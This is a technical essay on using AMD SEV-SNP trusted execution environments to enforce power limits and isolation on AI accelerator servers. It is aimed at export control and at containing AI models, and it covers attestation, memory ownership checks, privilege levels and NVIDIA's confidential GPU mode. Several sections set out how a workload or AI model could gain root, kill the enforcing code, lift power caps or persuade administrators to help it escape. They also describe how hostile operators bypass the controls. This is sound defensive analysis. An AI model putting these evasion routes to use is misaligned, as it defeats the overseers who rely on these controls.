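# Trusted execution environments such as AMD SEV-SNP as a place to enforce power limits and isolation on an AI accelerator

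## Power control and isolation of an accelerator, and who might resist them

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and is attached to an ordinary server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer in which the hardware protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including the software that runs the machine. One proposal for controlling AI hardware combines the two. A program inside a TEE controls whether the accelerator may run, and the server's operators cannot rewrite that program. SEV-SNP, from the chip company AMD, is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer that may share a physical server with others.

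Supporters of the proposal have rather different worries. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts export controls first. A chip smuggled to a forbidden buyer could stop working there. Similar machinery might later let governments check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms of this kind and lists off-switches built into the chip among those that still need research and development. Other supporters want to contain the AI model itself. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a server designed on the assumption that the model running on it may be trying to escape. Smugglers and misbehaving models pose such different threats that a design that stops one may do nothing about the other.

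### The parts of an AI server

*NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, a brochure from the server maker Supermicro, includes a machine with two AMD EPYC processors and eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of its own memory. The AMD processors and the software that runs the whole machine make up the host. That software includes the boot firmware, which starts the machine, and usually a hypervisor, which creates virtual machines, called guests, and gives them processor time, memory and devices. On a conventional server, the hypervisor can read and alter everything in a guest.

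The host loads programs and data onto the GPUs over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and its devices. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor cores, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU determines which memory each device may access. The GPUs communicate with each other over NVLink, a much faster link that runs through switch chips. They also have their own connections to the outside network. In the DGX B300, an Intel-based sibling of the Supermicro machine, NVIDIA puts eight network cards of 800 gigabits per second in the same tray as the GPUs and wires them directly to the GPUs, so controlling the host's own network port does not control the GPUs' network.

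Most of these parts contain small controllers that run firmware, low-level software that the manufacturer normally signs so that the hardware will reject a substitute. The two most important controllers are the AMD Secure Processor and the baseboard management controller (BMC). The AMD Secure Processor sits on the same chip as AMD's main cores, starts before they do, and holds the keys that SEV-SNP depends on. The BMC is a separate computer on the server board that controls power, cooling and remote administration. The NSA (2023), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned that a BMC runs independently of the operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down, and that an intruder who takes over its firmware can control the server remotely. The DGX B300 draws 14.5 kilowatts through twelve power supplies, and NVIDIA notes that only the BMC remains available when fewer than three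 of them are working.

### Slowing or stopping it, and cutting it off

Power control means changing whether or how fast the accelerator computes, by switching it off, resetting it, capping its power draw, or lowering its clock rate. Isolation means limiting the memory, other devices, networks and commands it can reach.

NVIDIA's standard management program, nvidia-smi, already offers most of the power controls, but they assume a cooperative administrator. The power limit, in watts, can only be set between a minimum and a maximum for each GPU, so a cap slows the work without ending it. An administrator with root, the account with full control of the operating system, can lock the GPU's clocks and just as easily unlock them. A reset can't be used to interrupt an application, because it requires that no application be using the GPU, and it leaves the GPU ready for new work. NVIDIA adds that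 a reset is "not guaranteed to work in all cases", with more risk of failure on a GPU that has hung, and advises power cycling the whole server if a GPU comes back unhealthy.

Mickens and colleagues separate isolation from power control in a six-level scale for handling a suspect model. At the "severed" level, the model loses every channel to the outside but its processors stay on, so that investigators can examine its memory. At the next level up, "offline", the processors lose power and the network and power cables physically disconnect. The last two levels damage the cables and then destroy the installation. Someone who wants to know what the model was doing would sever it, but would go further if they no longer trusted the machinery that does the severing.

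Isolation can also limit the size of the training runs that accelerators carry out together, since the largest runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Ansari reviews a proposal to keep traffic between chips below one gigabyte per second outside an authorised group. This cap may become less useful over time, because start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Slow links are therefore a weaker barrier than they were, although cutting the links entirely would still prevent chips from training together.

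### An eight-GPU server whose permission runs out

This example uses the AMD server above, but with eight B200 GPUs, because NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists SEV-SNP on two generations of AMD processor and includes the B200 but not the B300. The hypervisor starts one confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a TEE, and gives it all eight GPUs, the only arrangement NVIDIA supports. The virtual machine runs an operating system, NVIDIA's driver, an AI workload and a small program called the enforcing code, which holds a signed permission with an expiry date. The workload may use the GPUs while the permission is valid. If the permission expires without renewal, the enforcing code must stop all eight GPUs and keep them stopped.

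Customers can buy something close to this set-up. NVIDIA has released a mode that protects eight GPUs and four switch chips within one confidential virtual machine on its older H100 and H200 servers, and its current list of supported hardware adds the B200. Ansari, writing in April 2026, still counted the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of TEEs on accelerators. NVIDIA's mode removes that limitation within a server, but the confidential virtual machine does not extend across servers, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

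Customers cannot simply buy the ability to stop an accelerator, because the enforcing code does not directly control the power. The code sends a command to the driver, which passes it over PCIe to firmware on the GPU, and the firmware may fail to carry it out. The BMC and the power supplies could cut the current outright, but they are outside the virtual machine and controlled by whoever runs the host.

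### Four opponents and what each can touch

The workload is the party closest to the enforcing code. It may be a customer's program, or an AI model that writes and runs its own programs. In the simplest arrangement, it shares the virtual machine's processors, memory and driver with the enforcing code, and it routinely sends commands to the GPUs. If it gains root inside the virtual machine, it can lift a power cap or kill the enforcing code. It cannot directly reach the hypervisor, the BMC or the cables, but Mickens and colleagues plan for a model that persuades technicians or administrators to help it. In their design, the model runs on its own processor cores, which have no wiring to the memory of the cores that run the hypervisor, and the hypervisor inspects every request to a GPU or a network. Five of seven human administrators must agree to loosen the restrictions, while three can tighten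 them. This design requires new chips, which the example server does not have.

The operator of the host runs the hypervisor and usually the boot firmware and the BMC too. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile hypervisor can read and write any memory on the host, choose which physical memory backs the guest, inject interrupts, control the guest's devices, and pause, copy or move the guest. SEV-SNP makes the reading useless and the tampering detectable, but it does not prevent the operator from pausing or ending the guest. An operator who wants the GPUs back can end the virtual machine and assign all eight to a new one that has no enforcement code. The operator also carries the guest's network traffic and can block a cancellation notice, which is a good reason to use permissions that expire on their own.

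An owner who physically holds the hardware can do everything the operator can, and can also open the case. The owner could then attach equipment to the memory bus, swap the BMC (on the DGX B300 it sits on a replaceable module), or move the GPUs to another server. CNAS cautioned that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. For example, when researchers reported a way for someone with access to the motherboard to compromise SEV-SNP guests, AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside the published threat model.

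The same company often owns the hardware and operates the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP trusts that company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. This seems sensible for a cloud customer, since a rogue administrator is a more likely threat than a cloud provider attaching probes to its own boards. It doesn't help with a smuggled server, because whoever holds the server can't be trusted with the hardware either.

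The manufacturer, or an insider there, might also resist the controls. Whoever signs firmware can replace it, and in the example at least two companies do so, AMD for the Secure Processor and NVIDIA for the GPUs. An insider with access to NVIDIA's signing keys could produce firmware that the GPU accepts as genuine but that ignores stop orders, and no program running above that firmware could prevent it. SEV-SNP, as Asad and colleagues describe it, replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Ansari observes that the authority to disable chips remotely amounts to geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Those states would see the manufacturer as an opponent for the opposite reason, that it might stop machines that ought to run.

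Opponents with the same access to an accelerator can differ in what they dare to do. CNAS sorts the settings for such controls into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A company that cheats covertly has something to lose if inspectors find a broken seal. Ansari argues from nuclear inspection practice that hardware should show evidence of tampering, but should not be expected to make tampering impossible. An openly hostile owner who admits no inspectors would not care about the seal.

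### A guest protected from its host

In the white paper that set out SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treated the processor chip, the AMD Secure Processor and the guest as trusted. It assumed that everything else, including the hypervisor, the boot firmware and every PCIe device, might be malicious and might conspire. The aim was to let customers keep their data from cloud administrators. Enforcing power limits and isolation on an accelerator has a different aim, because it means restraining both parties that AMD trusted and parties that it did not.

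SEV-SNP does little to help restrain a guest and can get in the way. The hypervisor would be the natural place to control a dangerous workload, and Mickens and colleagues want their hypervisor to inspect everything the model does, but SEV-SNP is designed to prevent such inspection. Enforcement code inside the guest can observe the workload, but it is also more exposed to interference from it.

AMD explicitly guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor and can terminate a guest without the guest's cooperation. It does not guarantee the guest any minimum running time. This design is sound, because a guest that could keep the processor indefinitely could take over the whole machine. But it also means that if the code meant to restrain the host runs in a guest, the host can stop that code at any time.

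AMD's model treats the GPU as an untrusted device, and SEV-SNP keeps such devices out of the guest's private memory. This isolation protects the guest, but SEV-SNP does not control how the GPU uses its own memory, clock and network cards. Ansari ranks SEV-SNP below NVIDIA's on-GPU protection as a tool of AI governance for a related reason, which is that SEV-SNP's attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what code was loaded, mainly covers the CPU.

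SEV-SNP can still offer two protections that a root-level script on an ordinary server does not. If it works as designed, the operator cannot secretly edit the enforcing code or read its keys, and an outsider can check that the right code started.

### The reference monitor as a yardstick

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out a test for mechanisms of this sort. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them was malicious. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that carries out the checks must be tamper-proof and always invoked. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise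 nobody can know whether it meets the first two conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, has a broader version, the *general reference monitor concept*, which applies to any mechanism that enforces a constraint.

Anderson reasoned that, because the checks must always be invoked, any program exempt from them becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system, which acted on users' behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to verify.

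The example server has the same problem. Its enforcing code could be quite short, but the guest's operating system and NVIDIA's driver can command the GPUs without going through it, and the GPU's firmware has final control over the hardware. By Anderson's reasoning, all of them are therefore part of the mechanism, and a current Linux kernel alone is many times the size of GCOS III. An operator can also defeat constant invocation by starting a second virtual machine without the enforcing code. There is a fair case that SEV-SNP makes the mechanism tamper-proof against the operator, but its own threat model gives no basis for that claim against an owner with probes or a manufacturer with keys. Anderson left physical security, protected communications and correctly working hardware outside the concept, for others to supply. That was reasonable for an Air Force computer centre because the Air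 Force owned the building, but nobody else can supply them when the owner is the opponent.

The example also differs from Anderson's model when the enforcement mechanism fails. In Anderson's model, a program must go through the reference monitor to open a file, so if the monitor halts, the file stays closed. The GPUs in the example don't need approval for each calculation, so if the workload kills the enforcing code, they continue with the work they already have. Mickens and colleagues reverse this default with a heartbeat, a regular signal between the hypervisor's cores and the administrators' console. If either side stops receiving it, the machine goes offline.

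## What SEV-SNP guarantees to the code inside it

SEV-SNP is meant to keep the host from reading or secretly altering the enforcement code. AMD's rule against alteration is that when a guest reads its own private memory, either it gets the value it last wrote there or the processor raises an exception. AMD's white paper includes a disclaimer that each feature it describes is "a goal that AMD strived to achieve", but we assume for now that SEV-SNP works as designed.

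### From power-on to a running guest

When the server powers on, the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core, runs alone. On an earlier AMD family, according to the documentation of coreboot, an open-source boot firmware project, it executes a boot program that nobody can change after manufacture, finds the next piece of its firmware in a flash chip on the motherboard, and verifies that firmware before running it. On machines that use AMD's Platform Secure Boot, it also verifies the first stages of the host's boot firmware before releasing the main cores, according to the security firm IOActive (2024). SEV-SNP does not rely on this last check because its threat model treats the host's boot firmware as hostile.

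Once the hypervisor is running, it has the Secure Processor initialise SEV-SNP. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the Secure Processor checks that SEV-SNP is enabled and correctly configured on every core, and sets up the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each page of memory. *BREAKFAST*, a security study by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde from ETH Zurich, adds that the Secure Processor gives the IOMMU the table's location, so that the same ownership rules apply to devices.

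To start a guest, the hypervisor gives the Secure Processor a page of memory to store the guest's encryption key, its policy and a running measurement of its contents. The Secure Processor encrypts this record, and the RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to it. The key comes from a hardware random number generator, so two guests that boot identical images still have different keys. The Secure Processor loads the key into the memory controller, which encrypts the guest's private data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. Data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted. Whenever the guest pauses, the hardware also encrypts its registers.

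Next comes the measurement. The hypervisor supplies the guest's initial memory page by page, and for each page the Secure Processor updates a digest, a 384-bit fingerprint that it computes with the hash function SHA-384:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page, guest address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the previous digest, so the final value changes if one byte changes, a page is loaded at a different address, or the pages are loaded in a different order. In the typical launch that Asad and colleagues describe, the digest covers the guest's boot firmware, its Linux kernel, the small file system the kernel starts from, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything the guest later loads from a disk or a network. The enforcing code must therefore be part of the initial image, or the measured kernel must check it before running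 it.

The guest's owner also supplies a policy, which the Secure Processor fixes for the life of the guest. The policy can, for instance, forbid debugging, which would otherwise let the hypervisor decrypt the guest's memory. One field lets the owner require that the host disable Running Average Power Limit, an interface for metering and limiting the processor's own energy use. No field covers GPU power.

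An owner can also sign the expected digest in advance. If the hypervisor passes this signed block to the Secure Processor, the processor will not complete the launch of any other image. But the block is optional, so an operator who wants to run a different guest on the same machine can leave it out.

### The ownership check on every page

Encryption alone would not protect the enforcing code. The hypervisor controls which physical memory each guest address maps to, so it could restore an old copy of a page or swap two pages without reading them. This might bring back an expired permission that a cancellation had overwritten.

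The RMP exists to prevent this. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory, so the table takes up 1/256 of the memory it covers, or 4 GiB per TiB. Each entry records who owns the page, the guest address at which it should appear, whether the guest has accepted it, and what each privilege level inside the guest may do with it.

The processor checks the table after translating an address and before completing the access. A guest can use a private page only if the page's entry matches both the guest and the address, and shows that the guest has accepted the page. The hypervisor can write only to pages it owns. The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads, because reading a guest's private page yields only encrypted data.

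Suppose the enforcing code stores its permission at guest address A, which is backed by physical page X. A hostile hypervisor prepares a substitute page Y, assigns it to the same guest at the same address, and redirects A to Y. The new entry has the correct owner and address, but the hardware clears the mark of acceptance each time the hypervisor assigns a page, and only the guest can set it again. The guest's next read of A therefore raises an exception. Since the guest had already accepted a page at A, the exception can only mean that the host has moved something, and Asad and colleagues conclude that the guest should terminate or enter a safe state. If the guest accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y from then on. The guarantee depends partly on the guest's software, which must never accept the same address twice.

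These checks slow programs only slightly. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a slowdown of about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java for the first processors with SEV-SNP. AMD (2026) has since specified a shortcut that lets the processor skip the lookup in regions that belong entirely to the hypervisor.

The same check applies when a device such as a GPU or network card tries to read or write main memory by DMA. The IOMMU looks up the page in the RMP and blocks the request unless the page belongs to the hypervisor or the guest has shared it. Without this check, the hypervisor could use a device to overwrite enforcing code that it cannot overwrite directly. The guest and its GPUs therefore have to exchange data through shared pages, which the host can read, so the guest must encrypt anything sensitive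 before copying it there. Trusted I/O, a newer extension, lets a device that the guest has verified access the guest's private memory directly.

### Where the enforcing code ranks on the chip

The components of an AMD processor send each other requests over an internal network called Infinity Fabric, and the chip assigns each sender a trust level from 0 (the highest) to 7. Giersfeld and colleagues found these levels in the Secure Processor's source code, which AMD has published for its Zen 4 server chips. The Secure Processor has level 0. Level 2 goes to microcode, the built-in code that runs the cores, and to the system management unit, which manages the chip's power. Level 7 is the default and covers all other software on the cores, every device and any unknown source.

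The enforcing code is ordinary software running on the cores, so it sits at level 7, alongside the hypervisor it has to withstand and the GPUs it has to govern. Running inside a TEE does not raise its rank. Higher-ranking components protect it by maintaining keys and table entries, but this gives it no authority over the unit that manages the processor's power, let alone the one that manages a GPU's power.

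An SEV-SNP guest can send requests to the Secure Processor. AMD's specification lists nine kinds of guest message, which concern processor features, keys, attestation reports, migration to another machine and the clock. None of them orders a device to stop or slow down. A stop command that could override the hypervisor would have to be built into the Secure Processor's firmware, which AMD signs.

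### A monitor above the workload

SEV-SNP has an optional feature that can protect the enforcing code from a workload that gains root. A guest can divide itself into up to four virtual machine privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. These levels are unrelated to the chip's trust levels, which are numbered similarly. Each virtual processor runs at one level at a time, and each RMP entry for a private page holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level.

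When a guest accepts a page, level 0 receives full access and the lower levels receive none until level 0 grants it. A level can grant lower levels only the permissions it holds, and it cannot raise its own. These permissions are independent of the division between the kernel and applications, so malware that controls the Linux kernel at level 2 cannot read or change a page that level 0 has not shared.

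Level 0 usually holds a Secure VM Service Module, a small program that performs sensitive jobs for the rest of the guest. COCONUT, for example, is an open-source module written in Rust. A typical job is to emulate a security chip whose keys must stay out of the operating system's reach. Microsoft also uses the privilege levels in its Azure cloud to run operating systems that were not written for SEV-SNP. AMD's white paper outlines a stricter use, which is the closest SEV-SNP comes to restraining a guest. In this use, a security layer at level 0 decides which of the operating system's pages are writable or executable, as a trusted hypervisor could on an ordinary server. The layer can also intercept certain instructions that the operating system cannot complete without the hypervisor, examine them, and carry them out.

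For the example server, this suggests putting the enforcing code at level 0 and leaving Linux, NVIDIA's driver and the AI workload at level 2. Root access would then no longer be enough to rewrite the enforcing code. When the permission expired, the enforcing code could stop the driver from sending new commands by making the driver's pages non-executable, as long as it also kept the workload from loading a second copy of the driver elsewhere. This improves protection against a misbehaving model on a server with an honest operator.

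A monitor at privilege level 0 falls well short of Anderson's reference monitor. The privilege levels govern access to private pages in main memory, but the driver controls a GPU through the GPU's registers and shared pages. The RMP permissions cover neither, so the monitor does not intercept each command. To intercept them all, it would probably have to contain the driver, which would make it too large for anyone to verify. Cutting off the driver also does not stop work that the GPUs have already accepted.

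The arrangement also depends on the host's cooperation, because the hypervisor decides when each level runs. AMD's design partly addresses this with a flag that the operating system sets when it requests a service from level 0. Only level 0 clears the flag, so if it is still set when the operating system resumes, the operating system can tell that the hypervisor skipped the call. This check helps when the operating system needs the service, but a workload's owner who wants to avoid supervision has no reason to report that level 0 isn't running. A host working with that owner could keep running level 2 and never schedule level 0. The workload could not get more private memory, because only level 0 can accept it, but a training program that has already claimed its memory might not need more.

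### What an attestation report proves

The remote issuer of permissions has to distinguish the real enforcing code from an imitation. The issuer could start by sending a random number. The enforcing code would then create a cryptographic key pair, hash the public key with the random number, and send the Secure Processor a request for a report that includes the hash. The report is about a kilobyte long and also contains the launch digest, the policy, the firmware versions, some platform settings and the privilege level of the request. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key it derives from its firmware versions and secrets fused into the chip.

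The issuer then checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the digest with one it has calculated from its own copy of the image. If everything matches, it encrypts the permission so only the holder of the corresponding private key can read it. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the hash ties the key to the guest that requested the report.

The issuer also has to set a minimum firmware version and reject anything below it, because the hypervisor can have reports signed with the key for an older version. This gives operators time to distribute certificates after an update. The issuer may also want to know which physical chip it is dealing with, but AMD lets cloud providers use an alternative signing key whose certificates do not identify the chip. That key helps providers that don't want customers to fingerprint their machines, though it would be little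 use to an export-control inspector looking for a particular server.

Attestation identifies the code that the guest was launched with. It does not show that the code is correct, so an image with a back door still produces a valid report. A guest can request new reports for as long as it runs, but they all contain the digest from launch, even if the workload has since taken over the guest's kernel. Privilege levels help, because the monitor at level 0 erases the key for its channel to the Secure Processor from the page where the operating system could find it. A compromised kernel at level 2 then cannot obtain a report marked as coming from level 0. That report would still show only that the monitor was running, not what the workload was doing with the GPUs.

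The reports also travel through the host, like everything else the guest sends. Encryption and sequence numbers prevent the hypervisor from reading, altering or replaying messages between the guest and the Secure Processor, but the hypervisor can still block them. It can also set an option that makes the Secure Processor leave reports unsigned, with zeros in place of the signature. An issuer who requires a valid signature will reject such a report, but won't learn anything about the server from it.

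### What AMD's threat model leaves out

AMD's threat model mostly excludes attacks by an owner who opens the case. The white paper does cover someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later, which memory encryption defeats. It excludes tampering with the memory bus while the guest is running, because AMD considers such attacks very complex and says they require significant local access. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that researchers had carried out such an attack and, as with the memory aliasing attack, planned no mitigation.

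AMD has not applied the exclusion rigidly. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 fixes for a flaw that requires physical access, which AMD provided as an additional defence even though the flaw was outside the threat model. Current firmware also checks for one form of memory tampering at boot and includes the result in attestation reports. Asad and colleagues see such steps as a sign that AMD is narrowing the excluded category. That is encouraging, but an enforcement scheme aimed at hostile owners would rely on fixes that AMD does not promise to make.

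SEV-SNP's guarantees also mostly exclude side channels, in which an observer infers secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. The hypervisor can see when a guest pauses and which pages it touches. In *SNPeek*, a bulletin about a toolkit for such observation, AMD classified all the techniques as known and out of scope, but pointed to newer processor features that address some of them. Side channels matter here mainly because the enforcing code holds keys, and an operator who obtained one could bypass that code.

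How much protection a guest gets depends on the age of the processor. The table condenses AMD's published list for its EPYC server processors.

| EPYC generation | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 7001 | A separate memory encryption key for each guest, with 15 keys available |
| 7002 | Encryption of a paused guest's registers; 509 keys |
| 7003 | SEV-SNP itself, with isolation from a hostile hypervisor and attestation for guests |
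| 8004 and 9004 | 256-bit memory encryption; 1,006 keys |
| 8005 and 9005 | Hiding of encrypted data from the hypervisor, hardware filtering of interrupts, protection of performance counters; trusted I/O on the 9005 |
| 9006 | Faster RMP checks, a stronger root of trust, and mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks |

The 9006 entry is the most relevant to power limits and isolation because it is the first to list physical attacks as something the hardware addresses. The wording is too broad to show whether the mitigations would stop an owner with a probe on the memory bus. The mitigations are also only now becoming available. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD planned to launch the largest model in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027.

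### Withholding a secret and sending a stop order

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that a forbidden thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a needed thing eventually does. Enforcing code that has halted still satisfies the safety property that it never releases the key without a valid permission, but it fails the liveness property that the GPUs stop after the permission expires.

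Because the host can halt any guest at any time, the issuer can rely on a guest only for requirements that it would still meet while halted. (A stop order with a deadline is strictly a safety property, since there is a definite moment at which it fails. The practical test gives the same answer, because a halted guest misses the deadline.)

Suppose the permission on the example server expires at noon on Friday. The enforcing code holds the key to the next batch of encrypted training data and releases it only under a valid permission. The operator cannot get the key released by pausing, ending or disconnecting the guest. Restarting the guest produces a fresh copy without the key, and that copy has to satisfy the issuer again. Tampering with the guest's memory raises an exception, and if the guest responds by terminating, the key is still not released.

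Stopping the GPUs at noon takes several steps, and the operator can interfere with most of them. The hypervisor has to give processor time to the guest, and Asad and colleagues write that "Availability cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch". The enforcing code also needs a way to tell when it is noon. Newer processors offer the guest a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew, but it only counts elapsed time, so the date and time still have to come from outside through a network that the host controls. The driver and the GPU's firmware then have to carry out the command. SEV-SNP protects the code that would give the order, but it does not ensure that the order is sent, delivered or carried out. If the guest detects tampering, it should terminate, but that removes the only program on the server that was going to stop the GPUs.

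This kind of failure is also hard to recognise remotely. If the guest stops communicating, the issuer cannot tell whether the GPUs are idle, a cable has come loose, or the operator has shut down the guest and given all eight GPUs to another guest.

Withholding secrets has weaknesses too. The enforcing code cannot take back a key it has already released, and a model it has decrypted may remain in the GPUs' memory the next day. Requiring a new key for each hour's data, instead of one for the entire training run, lets the enforcing code refuse every hour rather than only once. Any running total it keeps only in its own memory, such as the hours of computing used so far, is lost when the operator restarts the guest, so the issuer has to keep the count. Refusing to release a key also affects only work that needs it. An operator whose model and data are unencrypted can start a guest without any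 enforcing code and never ask for the key.

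## How a confidential virtual machine takes control of an accelerator

The enforcing code runs in memory that SEV-SNP protects, but it controls the GPUs over a PCIe link that the host controls. The guest therefore needs to send commands that the host cannot read or alter, and to verify that a genuine GPU receives them. Engineers can do this with encrypted staging buffers in shared memory, or with trusted I/O, which lets a verified device access the guest's private memory.

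### Encrypted staging buffers

The guest and its GPUs exchange data through shared pages called staging buffers, or bounce buffers. To send a batch of training data, NVIDIA's driver encrypts it in the guest's private memory and copies the encrypted version to a staging buffer. The GPU fetches the copy by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The GPU sends results back the same way.

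The encryption method attaches a tag to each message, and an altered message no longer matches its tag. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends also count messages and feed the count into the encryption, so a message that the host records and resends fails the check. The host can still block messages, as it can between the guest and the Secure Processor.

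The encryption slows the work by an amount that depends on the workload, so an operator who is free to choose has a reason to leave the protection off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5% for a language model with 397 billion parameters on B300 GPUs. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger overheads for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, 62.8% at batch size 1 and 35.0% at batch size 64. Both tests used Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. Each submission of work to the GPU adds a fixed overhead, so small jobs slow down the most.

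### Trusted I/O and its four states

The newer method avoids routing data through shared memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard that AMD helped to write, specifies how a device proves its identity to a guest and protects the guest's data from the host. SEV-TIO, which AMD (2023) described in a white paper, applies the standard to SEV-SNP guests. The Secure Processor, acting for the guest, opens an encrypted session with a security module in the device using SPDM, a protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. Another standard encrypts the PCIe traffic, so a probe on the link would pick up only ciphertext.

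The Secure Processor also keeps a table that links each device to a guest and a privilege level, and the hypervisor cannot write to it. When a device requests access to memory, the IOMMU looks up the device in this table and applies the RMP check as though the request came from that guest.

SEV-TIO also protects the GPU's control registers by mapping them into the guest as private pages. A monitor at privilege level 0 could then perhaps use RMP permissions to deny less privileged guest software access to those pages, and forward only permitted commands to the GPU. AMD does not propose this use, and the monitor would still have to interpret the driver's commands well enough to filter them correctly.

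A TDISP device is always in one of four states, and the host and the guest have very different powers over them.

| State | Meaning | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can configure the device freely and give it to any ordinary guest, but it cannot reach private memory | The host, through the Secure Processor, without the guest's consent |
| Locked | The device freezes its security settings and does no work while the guest inspects it | The host, through the Secure Processor |
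| Run | The guest and the device exchange data | The guest, by accepting the device, after which the Secure Processor asks the device to start |
| Error | The device has detected a threat to the guest's data, and the host must unbind it to recover it | The device, for example when the host changes a frozen setting |

The host can put the device into any state except Run, which is the only state the guest can put it into. While the device is locked, the guest checks the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and a report of where its registers appear in memory. The guest can use that report to detect whether the hypervisor has mapped in another device's registers. If the guest is satisfied, it consents to the device entering Run. AMD does not describe any request that the guest alone could use to take a running GPU out of that state.

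Host software also carries the messages between the Secure Processor and the device, so the host can keep the guest's consent from taking effect.

In early 2026, trusted I/O was still mostly a plan for NVIDIA's GPUs. According to the conference version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), NVIDIA's driver 590 used staging buffers on both Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026. AMD supports trusted I/O only from the EPYC 9005 onward, but NVIDIA lists only the older Milan and Genoa generations for confidential containers. The example server therefore has to use staging buffers.

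AMD designed SEV-TIO for any device that implements TDISP, so its own Instinct accelerators could in principle join a guest this way. However, AMD does not mention Instinct in the white paper, whose main example is a programmable network card.

### Inside NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA has published little about how its confidential mode works inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of it on an H100 attached to an SEV-SNP guest. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some details remain uncertain. For instance, an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which of the GPU's controllers sets up the mode.

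According to the *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023), only a privileged call from the host can switch an H100 into or out of confidential mode, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The operator therefore decides whether the GPUs run in this mode, and the guest can only check whether they do.

Several small controllers on the GPU share the work. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the management firmware and takes requests from the driver. SEC2, a security controller, verifies and decrypts what the guest sends it but cannot encrypt a reply. The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU's memory and can encrypt and decrypt it on the way.

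At power-on, boot code built into the Foundation Security Processor checks that processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The driver in the guest then supplies the GSP's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part of the GSP's firmware, and that part verifies the rest. The GSP then starts SEC2, although on Blackwell SEC2 can start the GSP instead. Because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, any restriction that the enforcing code had set there would probably be lost when the next guest loads its own copy.

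The driver and the GSP next agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read every message. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, because the kernel and ordinary programs each use a separate key for each direction of transfer.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read. Once a compute engine has used this region, it faults if it tries to access memory outside the region. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt any data that leaves. Data inside the region is not encrypted. NVIDIA relies instead on memory in the GPU's package being difficult to probe, and its threat model excludes attackers who can probe it.

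A firewall restricts access to the control registers, which host administrators can normally read and change over PCIe. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential computing mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, leaving 1,042 readable fields (0.02%).

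The firewall hides most of what the host could otherwise see. NVIDIA has not explained what most of the remaining fields do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to do so. Their scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show whether the host can also write to these fields. The firewall also blocks the driver from accessing protected GPU memory directly, so the driver has to send requests to the GSP instead.

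### Proof that the GPU is genuine

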